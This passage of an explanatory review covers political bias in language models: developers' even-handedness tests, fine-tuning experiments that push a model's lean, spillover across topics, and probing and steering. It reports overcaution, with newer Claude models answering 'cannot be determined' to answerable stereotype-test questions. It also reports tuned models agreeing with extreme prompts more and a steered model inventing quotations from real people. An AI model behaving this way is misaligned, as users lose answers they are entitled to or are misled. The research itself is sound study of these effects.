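None of these results shows a clear fall in even-handedness. But comparisons within a row of the table are safer than comparisons between rows, because the company kept changing its method. For Opus 4.5, it switched extended reasoning off. For Opus 4.8, it pooled results with reasoning on and off. For Sonnet 5, it changed how the grader handled answers in unusual formats, which also shifted the older models' scores. With Opus 5, it began reporting results both with and without the system prompt. Sonnet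 4.5 refused 3% of prompts in November 2025 and Sonnet 5 refused 4.7% in June 2026, but these figures don't show whether the newer model is less willing to help or the difference comes from changes to the test.

The safest comparison is between models in the same system card. Mythos 5 fell 5.1 points short of a perfect even-handedness score and Mythos 5.1 fell 1.7 points short, which is about 69 and 23 failures on 1,350 pairs. The improvement came from funny stories that argue a political position and from requests to convince the user of something. Opus 5's improvement also came mostly from advocacy, such as persuasive essays, where Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 had more often treated one side more fully or attached disclaimers to only one side. So few failures remain that the test will soon be unable to measure further improvement.

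The rise in opposing views is harder to judge. Anthropic counts more of them as better, which is usually right when a user asks an open question. But a user who asks for a campaign speech may not want a paragraph on the merits of the opponent's plan, and Anthropic also wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints on request. Adding the same caveat to both sides' speeches would keep the even-handedness score high but make both speeches less useful.

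In the same system cards, scores on Anthropic's test of social stereotypes fell for a while. In this test, the model reads a short passage and answers a question about a person in it. When the passage contained the answer, Opus 4.8 got it right 72.1% of the time, down from 81.3% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic found that about 97% of Opus 4.8's wrong answers were "cannot be determined". Sonnet 5 had the same problem, scoring 72.4%, down from 88.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos 5.1 reached 89.9%.

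This drop makes the model less useful, but a bias score alone would not show it, because a model that declines to answer isn't stereotyping anyone. The stereotype test is not a political one, and there is no evidence that political tuning caused the drop. But training a model to be careful about sensitive subjects could plausibly have this effect, so developers that report a gain in neutrality should also report accuracy, as Anthropic does here.

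### Meta's claim about Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that leading models "historically have leaned left when it comes to debated political and social topics". *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (Axios, 2025) reports that the company's stated goal was to remove bias and make sure that Llama could articulate both sides of a contentious issue. Meta blamed the lean on the kinds of training data available on the internet, though Gizmodo pointed out that the company had not disclosed what data it used for Llama 4.

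Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3, according to EMARKETER's *Meta steers Llama 4 away from left-leaning answers, loosens topic restrictions*. Meta also said that the refusals were now "dramatically more balanced" and that the answers' political lean was comparable to Grok's.

Experts told Axios that Meta's effort looked more like an attempt to please the American right than to be neutral. 404 Media objected that Meta had singled out left-leaning bias, when most research on AI bias concerns discrimination by race, gender and nationality. Neither criticism is about whether the tuning worked.

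Anthropic's even-handedness score of 66% for Llama 4 Maverick is relevant to Meta's claim but doesn't directly contradict it, because a model can answer nearly every question and still write a better essay for one side. The companies' refusal rates also differ because they used different prompts. Llama refused 9% of Anthropic's prompts, which include jokes and persuasive essays, while Meta reported a rate under 2% on its own set of questions. Anthropic, which ran the harsher test, competes with Meta, and its grader was stricter on Llama than GPT-5 was as a grader.

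Independent evidence indicates that Meta had not removed Llama's political lean, though it may well have reduced it. In the approval study by Stray and colleagues, liberals liked Llama Maverick's default answers more than conservatives did, and the gap was one of the larger ones among the models. Matching Grok is also a weak standard of neutrality, since Promptfoo found that Grok 4, a later version than Meta could have used, was still left of centre.

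### Equal help and a default position

Claude Opus 4.8 matched a predecessor that Anthropic rated highly for even-handedness. The Washington Post's reporter, however, found that 43% of its answers contained only left-leaning positions and none contained only right-leaning ones. Both results can be correct because the two evaluations measured different things.

Suppose one user asks a model for an essay in favour of a wealth tax and another asks for an essay against it. The model's even-handedness depends on the difference in quality between the two essays. If a third user asks, "Should there be a wealth tax?" and the model replies that there should, that reply is its default position, which is not part of the comparison. A model can therefore be even-handed and still consistently favour one side when asked for its own view.

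Some of Anthropic's tasks ask for the model's opinion, so its test partly measures default positions. If opinion questions make up one of the nine task types and each type has the same number of pairs, a model could fail every opinion question and still score 89%. A strong default lean should also lower the even-handedness score a little, as the *IssueBench* results for GPT-4o-mini suggest, but far too little for that score to replace measuring the default.

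Anthropic and Promptfoo tested the same versions of two other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Gemini had the highest even-handedness in Anthropic's test, at 97%, followed by Grok at 96%. When Promptfoo made the models agree or disagree with political statements, Gemini averaged −0.44 and Grok −0.31, both clearly left of centre. Claude Opus 4, a close predecessor of Opus 4.1, averaged −0.29. Among the three developers' models, Gemini ranked first, Grok second and Claude third for both even-handedness and strength of left lean. With only three models, the matching order may be chance, but a high even-handedness score clearly doesn't indicate that a model is neutral by default.

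OpenAI's score is harder to reconcile with outside ratings, because two of the five kinds of bias it measures, personal opinions and one-sided coverage, should detect a left-leaning default. OpenAI found its GPT-5 models nearly objective on neutral questions, but the Post's reporter found that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers gave only left-leaning positions. GPT-5.5 may be more biased than the earlier models. The Post also limited answers to 30 words, which left little room to present a second side, while ChatGPT normally has that room.

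Those differences may not explain all of it. Stray and colleagues imposed no such limit, and conservative participants still approved of GPT-5.4's default answers less than liberal participants did. The gap was 0.12, the largest among the five default models. An answer can include both sides and still sound as if it came from one of them, and a grader with similar training may not detect this.

### Separating the causes of a gain

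The developers' reports contain one comparison that isolates the effect of an intervention. Anthropic runs the same model with and without its system prompt, so the difference in score comes from the prompt's instructions.

The published results also suggest that the prompt has less effect on newer models. Anthropic found that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 more without the prompt than with it, which means that the prompt added more to the older model's score. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 fit the same pattern, with a clear gain without the prompt and little change with it. Training seems to have produced some of the improvement that used to require the prompt. The smaller effect may also be partly a ceiling, since a model that already scores 98% has little room to improve.

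No one can break down the gain from training any further using the published figures. Between versions, a developer may change the training text, the model's size, the fine-tuning examples, the raters' instructions and the amount of reasoning before an answer. In November 2025, Anthropic found that switching reasoning on made no significant difference to Claude's results, but by June 2026 it reported that Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 were all more even-handed with reasoning on. A more capable model might also write two equally good essays without any political tuning, because it writes better essays in general.

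Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published scores for two versions of the same model that differ only in political tuning. Anthropic would have to train one copy with the political traits in its character training and one without them. OpenAI would need a GPT-5 that had gone through everything except the work on political bias. OpenAI's 30% and Anthropic's 3.4 points are each differences between two products, and deliberate political tuning could account for nearly all of each difference or very little.

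## Fine-tuning experiments that move the lean on purpose

University teams and independent researchers have compared copies of the same model that differ only in political tuning, a comparison missing from the developers' reports. Most of the models were small and open. Because the researchers know exactly what they changed, their experiments are the strongest evidence on how fine-tuning changes a model's political lean.

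### How an experiment works

Researchers first measure the lean of an existing chat model, then collect training examples, usually political questions with answers that all take one side or all cover both. After fine-tuning the model on these examples, they repeat the measurement on the topics in the examples and on topics the examples left out. A change on the trained topics shows that the tuning worked, and a change on the other topics is spillover.

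Several of the studies below save computing time with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which keeps an original weight matrix *W* fixed and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the model uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the short side of each thin matrix is 16, training sets 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%. Training so few numbers doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour.

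### Early demonstrations

In February 2023 Rozado announced RightWingGPT. According to his description, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023), he tuned a model from the GPT-3 family, closely related to ChatGPT, to favour low taxes, the traditional family and a ban on drugs. The training data included 354 right-leaning answers to questions from 11 political orientation tests and 489 longer answers, according to *The Crazy Years*, a forum thread that quotes more of his post. A press account reposted in Slashdot's *Researcher Builds RightWingGPT to Highlight Potential Bias in AI Systems* put the total at about 5,000 data points, perhaps because it counted reworded copies. Rozado reports a computing cost of only $300 in the Manhattan Institute's *The Perils of Political and Demographic Biases Embedded in AI Systems*.

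The price is the most striking part of this demonstration, but the measurement is weak because a model trained on answers to political tests can score as right-wing on those tests by repeating what it learned. A later pair of models avoids much of this problem. *How Chatbots became Political* reports that Rozado made LeftWingGPT and a new RightWingGPT from GPT-3.5 Turbo for about $2,000 in total, using sources such as *The New Yorker* for the first and *National Review* for the second. Both models landed on the expected sides in all four parts of his 2025 comparison, three of which used free text.

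PoliTune, a 2024 project at Brown University, trained models on pairs of answers to the same question, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. Each model learned to produce one kind and avoid the other. Because both answers address the same question, the model can't simply learn to talk more about a topic such as taxes. In Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned to reflect specific political ideologies* (2024), the researcher Sherief Reda said his team could make different models answer like a person who leans left or like one who leans right.

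In 2023, Feng and colleagues found that training on partisan data shifted a model's lean and also made it worse at tasks such as detecting misinformation, according to a summary by Yang, Han and Baldwin in *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) calls experiments of this kind a proof of concept across models and training methods. They show that anyone with a few hundred dollars can choose which way a model leans, but a different kind of experiment is needed to test whether anyone can control how far it moves and on which topics.

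### Training on one topic moves the others

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, measured how fine-tuning a model on one political topic affects its lean on others. They used about 6,000 questions on crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. They fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on the right-leaning answers to one topic at a time, then tested them with 100 questions on each of the six topics. GPT-4o-mini labelled every answer left (−1) or right (+1), and the average was the model's lean.

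Before tuning, Llama 3.1 8B leaned left on every topic, from −0.21 on science to −0.78 on race and the economy. Zhang and colleagues measured spillover as the root mean square of the changes in lean on the five untrained topics. A spillover of 0.5 means the lean on those topics typically moved by about half a point on a scale two points wide.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns come from attempts to limit the spillover by freezing some of the network's *neurons*, the units that each compute one number inside a layer.

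| Training topic | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random neurons frozen | "General political" neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Race | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Economy | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Immigration | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Science | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

These effects are very large. The untuned model's average lean on the five topics other than crime was −0.55. If training on crime had moved each of those topics 0.85 to the right, the average would have become +0.30, and a developer who wanted a tougher line on crime would have got a model that also leaned right on the economy and immigration.

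The scoring probably exaggerates the size of the shift. GPT-4o-mini could not label an answer neutral, and the prompt told the models to reflect a political leaning without naming it. An answer that moves from slightly left to slightly right counts as a jump from −1 to +1. A shift of 0.85 means that about 42% of the answers changed label, but none of them had to become strongly partisan. The comparison between the columns is more reliable because they all use the same scoring.

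### Freezing the shared neurons

To find the neurons involved, Zhang and colleagues made a left-tuned and a right-tuned copy of a model for each topic. They ran the same text through both copies and measured how much each neuron's output differed. For each topic, they selected the 5% of neurons with the largest differences. They called the neurons selected for all six topics "general political neurons" and classed the rest of each selection as specific to its topic.

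The lists overlapped heavily. General neurons made up about 4.35% of the network and topic-specific ones about 0.65%, so roughly 87% of the neurons that mattered for one topic mattered for all of them. (The two shares add up to 5% because the researchers set the threshold there.)

Because overlap alone wouldn't prove that these neurons control the lean, the team copied their outputs from a right-tuned model into the original one while it was answering questions. Copying the general neurons' outputs moved answers to the right across topics, while copying those of the topic-specific neurons mostly affected answers on their own topic. This is good evidence that the neurons help cause the lean, though they could also carry something correlated with politics in the training data. In one published example, the left-leaning answer says the justice system is unfair and the right-leaning one advises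 against generalising, so the two differ in tone as well as in politics.

A method called InhibitFT reduces spillover by freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning while the rest of the network learns. It cut Llama 3.1 8B's average spillover from 0.63 to 0.42. The shift on the trained topic remained about as large as before. Freezing the same number of random neurons did not help, so the choice of neurons matters.

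Zhang and colleagues report this as a 20% reduction, but their figure is the difference between the two averages, 0.21 on a scale from −1 to +1. In relative terms, spillover fell by a third. For the other three models it fell by 35% to 40%, from 0.38 to 0.23, from 0.56 to 0.36 and from 0.52 to 0.32. The drop from 0.38 to 0.23 is a difference of 0.15, although the text of the paper reports it as 20.3%. When the training topic was science, the method barely reduced spillover in Llama 3.1 8B.

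Freezing more neurons doesn't solve the problem either. When the team varied the threshold for Llama 3.1 8B, average spillover was 0.51 at 2.5%, 0.42 at both 5% and 7.5%, and 0.58 at 25%, almost as high as with no freezing. They suggest that a wider threshold sorts general and topic-specific neurons less accurately. A developer has to find the best threshold by trial, and even that one leaves most of the coupling in place.

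Coupling could help someone who wants a model to be neutral on every topic, because training examples on a few topics would also affect topics without examples. But the effect is uneven. In the table, the effects of training on crime spread much further than those of training on gender, and an untrained topic may stop short of neutral or go past it.

### Two hundred answers about economics

All the examples in that experiment were openly political. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested whether dry, respectable material has the same effect. They wrote 200 economics questions, each with a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer in academic prose. Every answer was factually defensible, and the right-leaning ones stressed free markets and fiscal restraint. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers,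 with four passes through the examples.

The right-tuned and left-tuned copies each moved in the direction of their tuning on most of the other subjects tested, including criminal justice, the environment and medicine. They shifted less on everyday matters such as holidays and food, and hardly at all on questions chosen to have no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. The same pattern appeared when the models had to choose between two fixed answers, which a program could score without a model grader.

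Graham and colleagues also found some extreme answers. They wrote 85 prompts probing hard-right views and 85 probing hard-left views, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers for extremity from 0 to 1.

| Training data | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

In the second row, fine-tuning on right-leaning economics raised the score by 0.19 on hard-right prompts and by 0.20 on hard-left ones, which is odd if it only moved the model to the right. Many of the prompts push for an extreme answer, so part of the change may be that the tuned model disagrees with users less, whatever their politics. But leading prompts can't explain the whole change, because 28% of the right-tuned model's answers to eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?" were extreme, compared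 with none of the original model's.

Musical taste had an even stronger effect. GPT-4.1 scored 0.65 on the hard-right prompts after training on 100 answers in the voice of a conservative, working-class American who likes country music, although those answers contained no economic policy. The most likely explanation is that the model learned what kind of person was talking and then answered other questions as that person would. This would also explain why the shifts were weaker when the team rewrote the economics answers in the usual ChatGPT style, since that style suggests an assistant rather than a person with a party affiliation.

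The most useful result for a developer who wants neutrality is that training GPT-4.1 on balanced economics answers also moved it to the right on other topics, including criminal justice. Graham and colleagues interpret this to mean that balanced economics still has right-coded implications relative to the original model. The shift could also be an intended correction, because balanced answers lie to the right of a model that starts on the left. The published shifts are distances from the original GPT-4.1, so they don't show which topics ended up closer to neutral.

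### When mathematics changes a political score

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these findings. The researchers fine-tuned four small models on eight datasets, with one political and one non-political dataset for each of four tasks, such as summaries of political news and summaries of scientific papers. They gave the models the Political Compass Test with ten wordings and eight settings for how the model picks its words, which produced 2,693 usable results.

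Fine-tuning on non-political data caused a statistically significant change in scores in 26 of 32 comparisons, and fine-tuning on political data did so in 24. Averaged over 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, the economic score moved by 1.26 points after non-political training and by 1.24 after political training, on a scale from −10 to +10. Training on mathematical questions and answers moved Llama 3's economic score by 3.20 points, while training on political questions and answers moved it by 0.40. Kamal and colleagues conclude that the content of the training data made no difference and that the test may not be valid for language models.

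The first part of that conclusion is overstated. Counting significant changes shows only how often a score moved, and models trained on different content often ended up far apart. For instance, film reviews shifted Mistral's economic score by 0.43 points, while political news articles shifted it by 3.29. The significance tests are also lenient, because they treat 80 results per model as separate observations. Kamal and colleagues found that the eight settings made very little difference, so the number of separate observations was closer to ten.

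Some of the movement could also be due to chance, since a second training run on the same data with a different random starting point might produce a different political score. The team trained three copies of each model on the scientific summaries and reported that the copies were equivalent, but the published comparison covers the quality of the summaries, not the political scores. Even on quality, Falcon's copies differed widely, scoring 0.20 in one run and 0.48 in another for overlap with the reference summaries.

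Most of the apparent conflict comes from the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained on answers that all took the same side, and so did Graham and colleagues, apart from their balanced set. The political datasets in the factor analysis mostly did not favour one side. The news articles, for example, came from left, right and centre, and the task was to identify each article's leaning, which a model can learn to do without changing its own.

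Much of the rest comes from the test itself. Under the scoring formula that Debevc and colleagues worked out, training on mathematics could have moved Llama 3 by 3.20 points by reversing about three economic answers. Training on any narrow task can also change how readily a model agrees or picks the strongest option, and the test scores these habits as political positions. The training method, LoRA, is a less likely cause, because Graham and colleagues also used it when they repeated their experiment on an open Gemma model and still found the political shift.

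Training two copies of a model, one on right-leaning answers and the other on left-leaning answers to the same questions, can separate the effect of the answers' politics from the drift that training causes regardless of politics. Let *R* be the change in lean of the right-trained copy and *L* the change in lean of the left-trained copy. The average, (*R* + *L*)/2, estimates the drift, and half the difference, (*R* − *L*)/2, estimates the political effect. In an invented example where *R* is +0.50 and *L* is −0.10, the drift is +0.20 and the political effect is 0.30. A researcher who had trained only the right-leaning copy would have attributed the full 0.50 to politics. The estimate is rough because a model that already leans far left has little room to move further left.

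By this standard the economics experiment is the most convincing of the three, because its mirrored datasets moved the model in opposite directions on most subjects, which general drift can't explain. The spillover figures from Zhang and colleagues compare a right-tuned copy with the untuned model, so some of the 0.63 may be drift. The factor analysis suggests that drift could account for a substantial part of it.

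### Training towards even treatment

The experiments so far mostly pushed a model to one side. Training towards neutrality needs examples or rewards that favour balance, and researchers have recently tried preference training for this. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that slanted prompts reduced the quality of summaries of political text by similar amounts in models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Because the larger size gave no protection, the researchers turned to *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected.

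DPO gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* an implicit reward,

*r* = *β* log [*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*)],

where *π* is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, *π*₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, and *β* is a constant. The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is −log *σ*(*r*₊ − *r*₋), where *r*₊ belongs to the preferred answer, *r*₋ to the rejected one, and *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). At the start both rewards are 0 and the loss is 0.693. If *β* is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer while halving that of the rejected one, the difference between the rewards is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626.

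The formula contains no target for the political lean. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers grows, and only the choice of training pairs determines what separates them. If every rejected answer leans left, the model can widen the gap by learning to be balanced or to avoid anything that sounds left-wing. Using rejected answers from both sides would make such avoidance less effective at lowering the loss.

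In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a reward that does peak in the middle. They wanted to reduce uneven treatment of matching subjects. For instance, when asked for critiques, GPT-5.5 wrote a long one of Christianity but refused a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a more guarded critique instead. For each training topic, the team generated one left-leaning and one right-leaning reference answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated where the trained model's answers fell between the two on a scale from 1 to 5, and a 3 earned the highest reward.

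A model can score as balanced by saying very little, so the team multiplied the reward for balance by a reward for helpfulness. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1. An empty but perfectly balanced answer earns 1 × 0 = 0, while a helpful answer with a slight slant might earn 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If the rewards were added, the empty answer would still get half the maximum. On a second set of prompts, the team rewarded helpfulness alone. Phan and colleagues explain that rewarding only balance produces hedging and refusals, while rewarding only helpfulness produces a model that argues for whatever it is prompted to support.

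They applied the method to Qwen3-14B, an open model, with about 500 prompts of each kind. GPT-5.5 graded the results, and a different model had given the rewards.

| Model | Even rhetoric | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

Training on a thousand prompts closed about half of the distance to perfectly even rhetoric and nine tenths of the distance to full helpfulness. These are large gains, especially for so few prompts. The trained model's lead over the commercial models means less, because the test uses the same list of 38 rhetorical techniques that guided its training, and Grok and GPT-5.5 were not trained on it.

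The second column averages the scores of individual answers, so its original name, "Helpfulness Consistency", is also not quite accurate. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would get 50%, and so would one that half-helped both. This hardly matters at 95.1%, because with equal numbers of prompts for each side, the largest possible gap is between full help for one and about 90% for the other.

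The spillover here was welcome, because the model came to value the lives of different groups more equally. The team inferred these values from the model's choices between outcomes that affected different groups. Before training, Qwen3-14B valued every non-white racial group below white people, and afterwards it valued all four groups much more equally. Similar tests on religion, political orientation and public figures also moved towards equality. The training rewarded balanced essays and did not address the value of lives, so these results are further evidence that political tuning affects behaviour well beyond its training examples.

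Like OpenAI's bias score, neither percentage shows whether a model leans left or right, so an overshoot to the right could look like an improvement. The reward makes this unlikely because it peaks midway between Gemini's two reference answers, provided that those answers are equally far from the centre. If the left-leaning answer is mild and the right-leaning one is strong, their midpoint leans right, and training will push the model towards it.

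### Dose

A developer who wants to stop at a chosen lean needs to know how the shift grows with the amount of training. An ideal experiment would train copies of a model on 25, 50, 100 and 200 examples and plot the lean of each. Zhang and colleagues used one training recipe throughout, and Kamal and colleagues varied only which datasets they used, so neither study includes such a plot.

The economics experiment only partly tests how the number of examples affects a model's lean, but it suggests that the number is a poor guide to the size of the shift. One version used 62 practical questions about business and finance, and another used the full 200 questions with answers in the usual ChatGPT style. The 62 practical answers generally moved GPT-4.1 further, so over this range the voice of the answers apparently mattered more than their number. A developer who found that 100 examples were enough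 would have to test that again after rewriting them.

Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples into the system prompt of the untuned GPT-4.1 and asked the same test questions. The answers shifted in the same direction as they did after fine-tuning, but less far, and the most extreme answers appeared mainly after fine-tuning. A developer could use this method to find out which topics a dataset is likely to affect before paying for training, but not to predict how large the effect will be.

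Yang and colleagues tested how well models predict the votes of members of the European Parliament. They call one condition "instruction-tuned", but they only added a sentence naming the member's political group to the prompt and left the weights unchanged. With this label, Gemini 2.5's accuracy for the conservative ECR group rose from 76% to 87%, while Llama 3.2's fell from 54% to 50%. These results measure how well a model uses a hint about someone else's politics, not the model's own lean.

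### Costs in other abilities

Political tuning did little damage to most of the other abilities researchers tested, though the misinformation result from Feng and colleagues is an exception. Graham and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. Zhang and colleagues found little change in whether answers were grammatical and relevant to the question. Phan and colleagues report that their training preserved overall helpfulness.

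The exception may be the more informative result. School mathematics has very little to do with politics, so it is one of the skills least likely to be damaged by a political change. But partisans disagree about misinformation, and a model that has learned one side's view of the world could plausibly learn its blind spots too. A developer checking for harm should therefore test factual questions close to the tuned topics, such as the effects of a minimum wage or the crime rate among immigrants.

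In the economics study, the team also tested fine-tuning outside politics. They trained GPT-4.1 on food-safety answers that were accurate but imitated the tone of a wellness magazine. On prompts from users with dangerous false beliefs, the model's score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Training on accurate marketing copy for food supplements lowered the score to 0.59, and a mathematics test would not have revealed either drop.

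An overall score can also rise while performance for one group falls sharply. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 on 5,000 parliamentary speeches to guess whether the speaker was a man or a woman, hoping to make it guess "man" less often. Overall accuracy rose from 60.0% to 60.7%, but the F1 score for women fell from 37 to 20. This score combines the share of women the model identified with how often its guesses of "woman" were right. The same training lowered Mistral Large's score for women from 45 to 32. The task was not political, but a developer who tunes for neutrality and checks only average accuracy could miss a similar loss, for example if the model became better on questions about taxes and much worse on questions about abortion.

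## Studies of training stages and internal representations

Training that changes a model's political answers may remove its old lean or only suppress it. An unusual prompt, a little more training or a change to the model's internal signals can bring back a suppressed lean, while a model whose lean was removed is no more likely to return to it than to adopt any other. A questionnaire can't distinguish the two, but a developer who plans to update the model needs to know which has happened. To find out, researchers have measured models at successive stages of training and have read and altered their internal representations.

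### Where in training the lean appears

In an early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared base models with models tuned on human feedback. They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys, then compared the probability each model assigned to each option with the answers of different groups of Americans. A similarity of 1 means that the model's distribution over the options is identical to the group's. The table shows four of the OpenAI models.

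| Model | Very conservative people | Moderates | Very liberal people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada (base) | 0.811 | 0.822 | 0.791 |
| davinci (base) | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.768 |
| text-davinci-001 (tuned) | 0.697 | 0.716 | 0.708 |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.711 |

The base models were slightly closer to very conservative people than to very liberal ones, and the tuned models were closer to the liberals. A model that spreads its probability across all the options will resemble every group fairly well, so the base models' results don't mean they had conservative opinions. The last model in the table concentrated its probability on a few answers, with an approval rating above 99% for Joe Biden. It therefore matched all three groups less well than davinci did, and the match fell most for conservatives. It still expressed conservative views on religion. Tuning on human feedback combines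 example answers, ratings and several goals, and this comparison doesn't show which of them caused the shift.

One suspected source of political leaning was the *reward model*, a separate model that learns from ratings and then scores answers during preference training. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) used three public reward models to score 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. GPT-3.5 had written each pair to match in topic, style and length. All three reward models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

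The team then tried to remove the influence of human preferences by training reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three sizes of base model and four collections of facts, from science questions to Wikipedia entries, and removed the few political examples. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher, and the gap usually grew with model size.

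The results by topic don't fit well with the idea that the facts themselves favour the left. Both kinds of reward model preferred the right-leaning statements on taxation, and the truth-trained ones also did so on the death penalty, which is mostly a question of values. The base models may have learned from their original text that accurate prose and certain political positions tend to appear together. Style could also play a part, since a crude model that used only three-word sequences reproduced the lean on one of the four collections, though not consistently on the others. If GPT-3.5 wrote the left-leaning statements better, the reward models may have scored them higher partly for the writing. Fulay and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

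A left-leaning reward model affects the final model's politics only if preference training passes the lean on. For *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues saved copies of small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models from the base version through both later training stages. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics and had GPT-4o label the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Fine-tuning had a large effect early in training. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chat model, raised the probability that the smallest Llama gave a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, with almost all of the increase in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a machine-written set of instructions and answers, barely changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised the probability of a supportive one by 15 points. The difference comes from the datasets,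 since about 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Their makers wanted to teach models to follow instructions, so a model can pick up a political stance, or a tendency toward neutrality, from data chosen for another purpose.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on standard datasets rarely changes what fine-tuning has established, but some of their figures show large shifts. On climate change, PPO, a method that trains against a reward model, raised support by 20 points, and SimPO, which does not use one, raised it by 27. In the same comparison, all three methods raised support at least slightly on climate change, abortion and immigration. Such support is usually a left-leaning position in the United States, so the shift is in the direction expected from the reward-model results.

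The team attributes the smaller effects to standard datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers differ mostly in style. When they built pairs that took opposite sides, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points in a model that already leaned that way, but shifted the model only partway towards opposition when the pairs favoured that side. PPO hardly changed the model's position in either case, probably because its formula penalises departures from the fine-tuned model. The effect of political examples can therefore depend on the training method and the model's initial leaning.

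### How the mixture of examples sets the lean

Of the studies covered here, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, come closest to an experiment missing from the fine-tuning studies, one that varies the dose of partisan training data. They took 200 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans most often choose different answers, and trained base models on mixtures of the two parties' answers, from 0% to 100% Democratic in steps of ten percentage points. They scored the models by the share of Democratic answers among all answers that matched either party's.

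On questions that the training covered, the models' scores were more extreme than the training mixture. A 70% Democratic mixture produced a score above 0.7, and a 30% mixture produced one below 0.3. On other questions, the score followed the mixture more weakly and changed little when the mixture was below 30% or above 70% Democratic. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, their scores came close to the proportions in the data.

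A model can also acquire a political lean from training data with no political content. Liu and colleagues had pairs of models with opposite leans each answer 5,000 questions from tests of common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics, then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models diverged politically in the same directions as the models that wrote the answers, even when trained only on mathematics. Many developers train small models on the output of larger ones, and on this evidence they should test the small models for political lean whatever the subject of the training data.

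### Reading a political direction from internal signals

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a layer's internal signals, *h*, to predict something about the text. To predict party, training finds a list of weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*, that make the sigmoid *σ*(*w*·*h* + *b*) close to 1 for Republican text and close to 0 for Democratic text. The dot product *w*·*h* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Geometrically, *w* is a direction, and the dot product measures how far a text lies along that direction.

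Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained probes on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Probes on the earliest layers did little better than chance, but a probe at layer 18 of 32 scored a Republican tweet above a Democratic one about 94% of the time. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, its answers were right 64.4% of the time. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, but if the probe's scores for each party follow bell curves of equal width, the published gap between the parties' scores implies that the probe could sort about 83% of tweets correctly. The model's internal signals therefore contain much more partisan information than its direct answers.

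A model can recognise Republican writing without leaning Republican. It needs that ability to summarise both parties' positions fairly or to write a convincing speech for either. A probe will also use anything that distinguishes the two parties' tweets, including subject matter and layout.

Activation steering tests whether the direction affects what the model writes. Tam added a multiple of it at layer 18, with a length 15% to 30% that of *h*, while the model completed 150 political sentences. When steered left, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with a passage on fair and universal coverage; when steered right, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" and invented a quotation from a real Republican congressman. The model fabricated quotations from real people in both directions, which is a serious drawback for any developer who wants to correct a lean this way.

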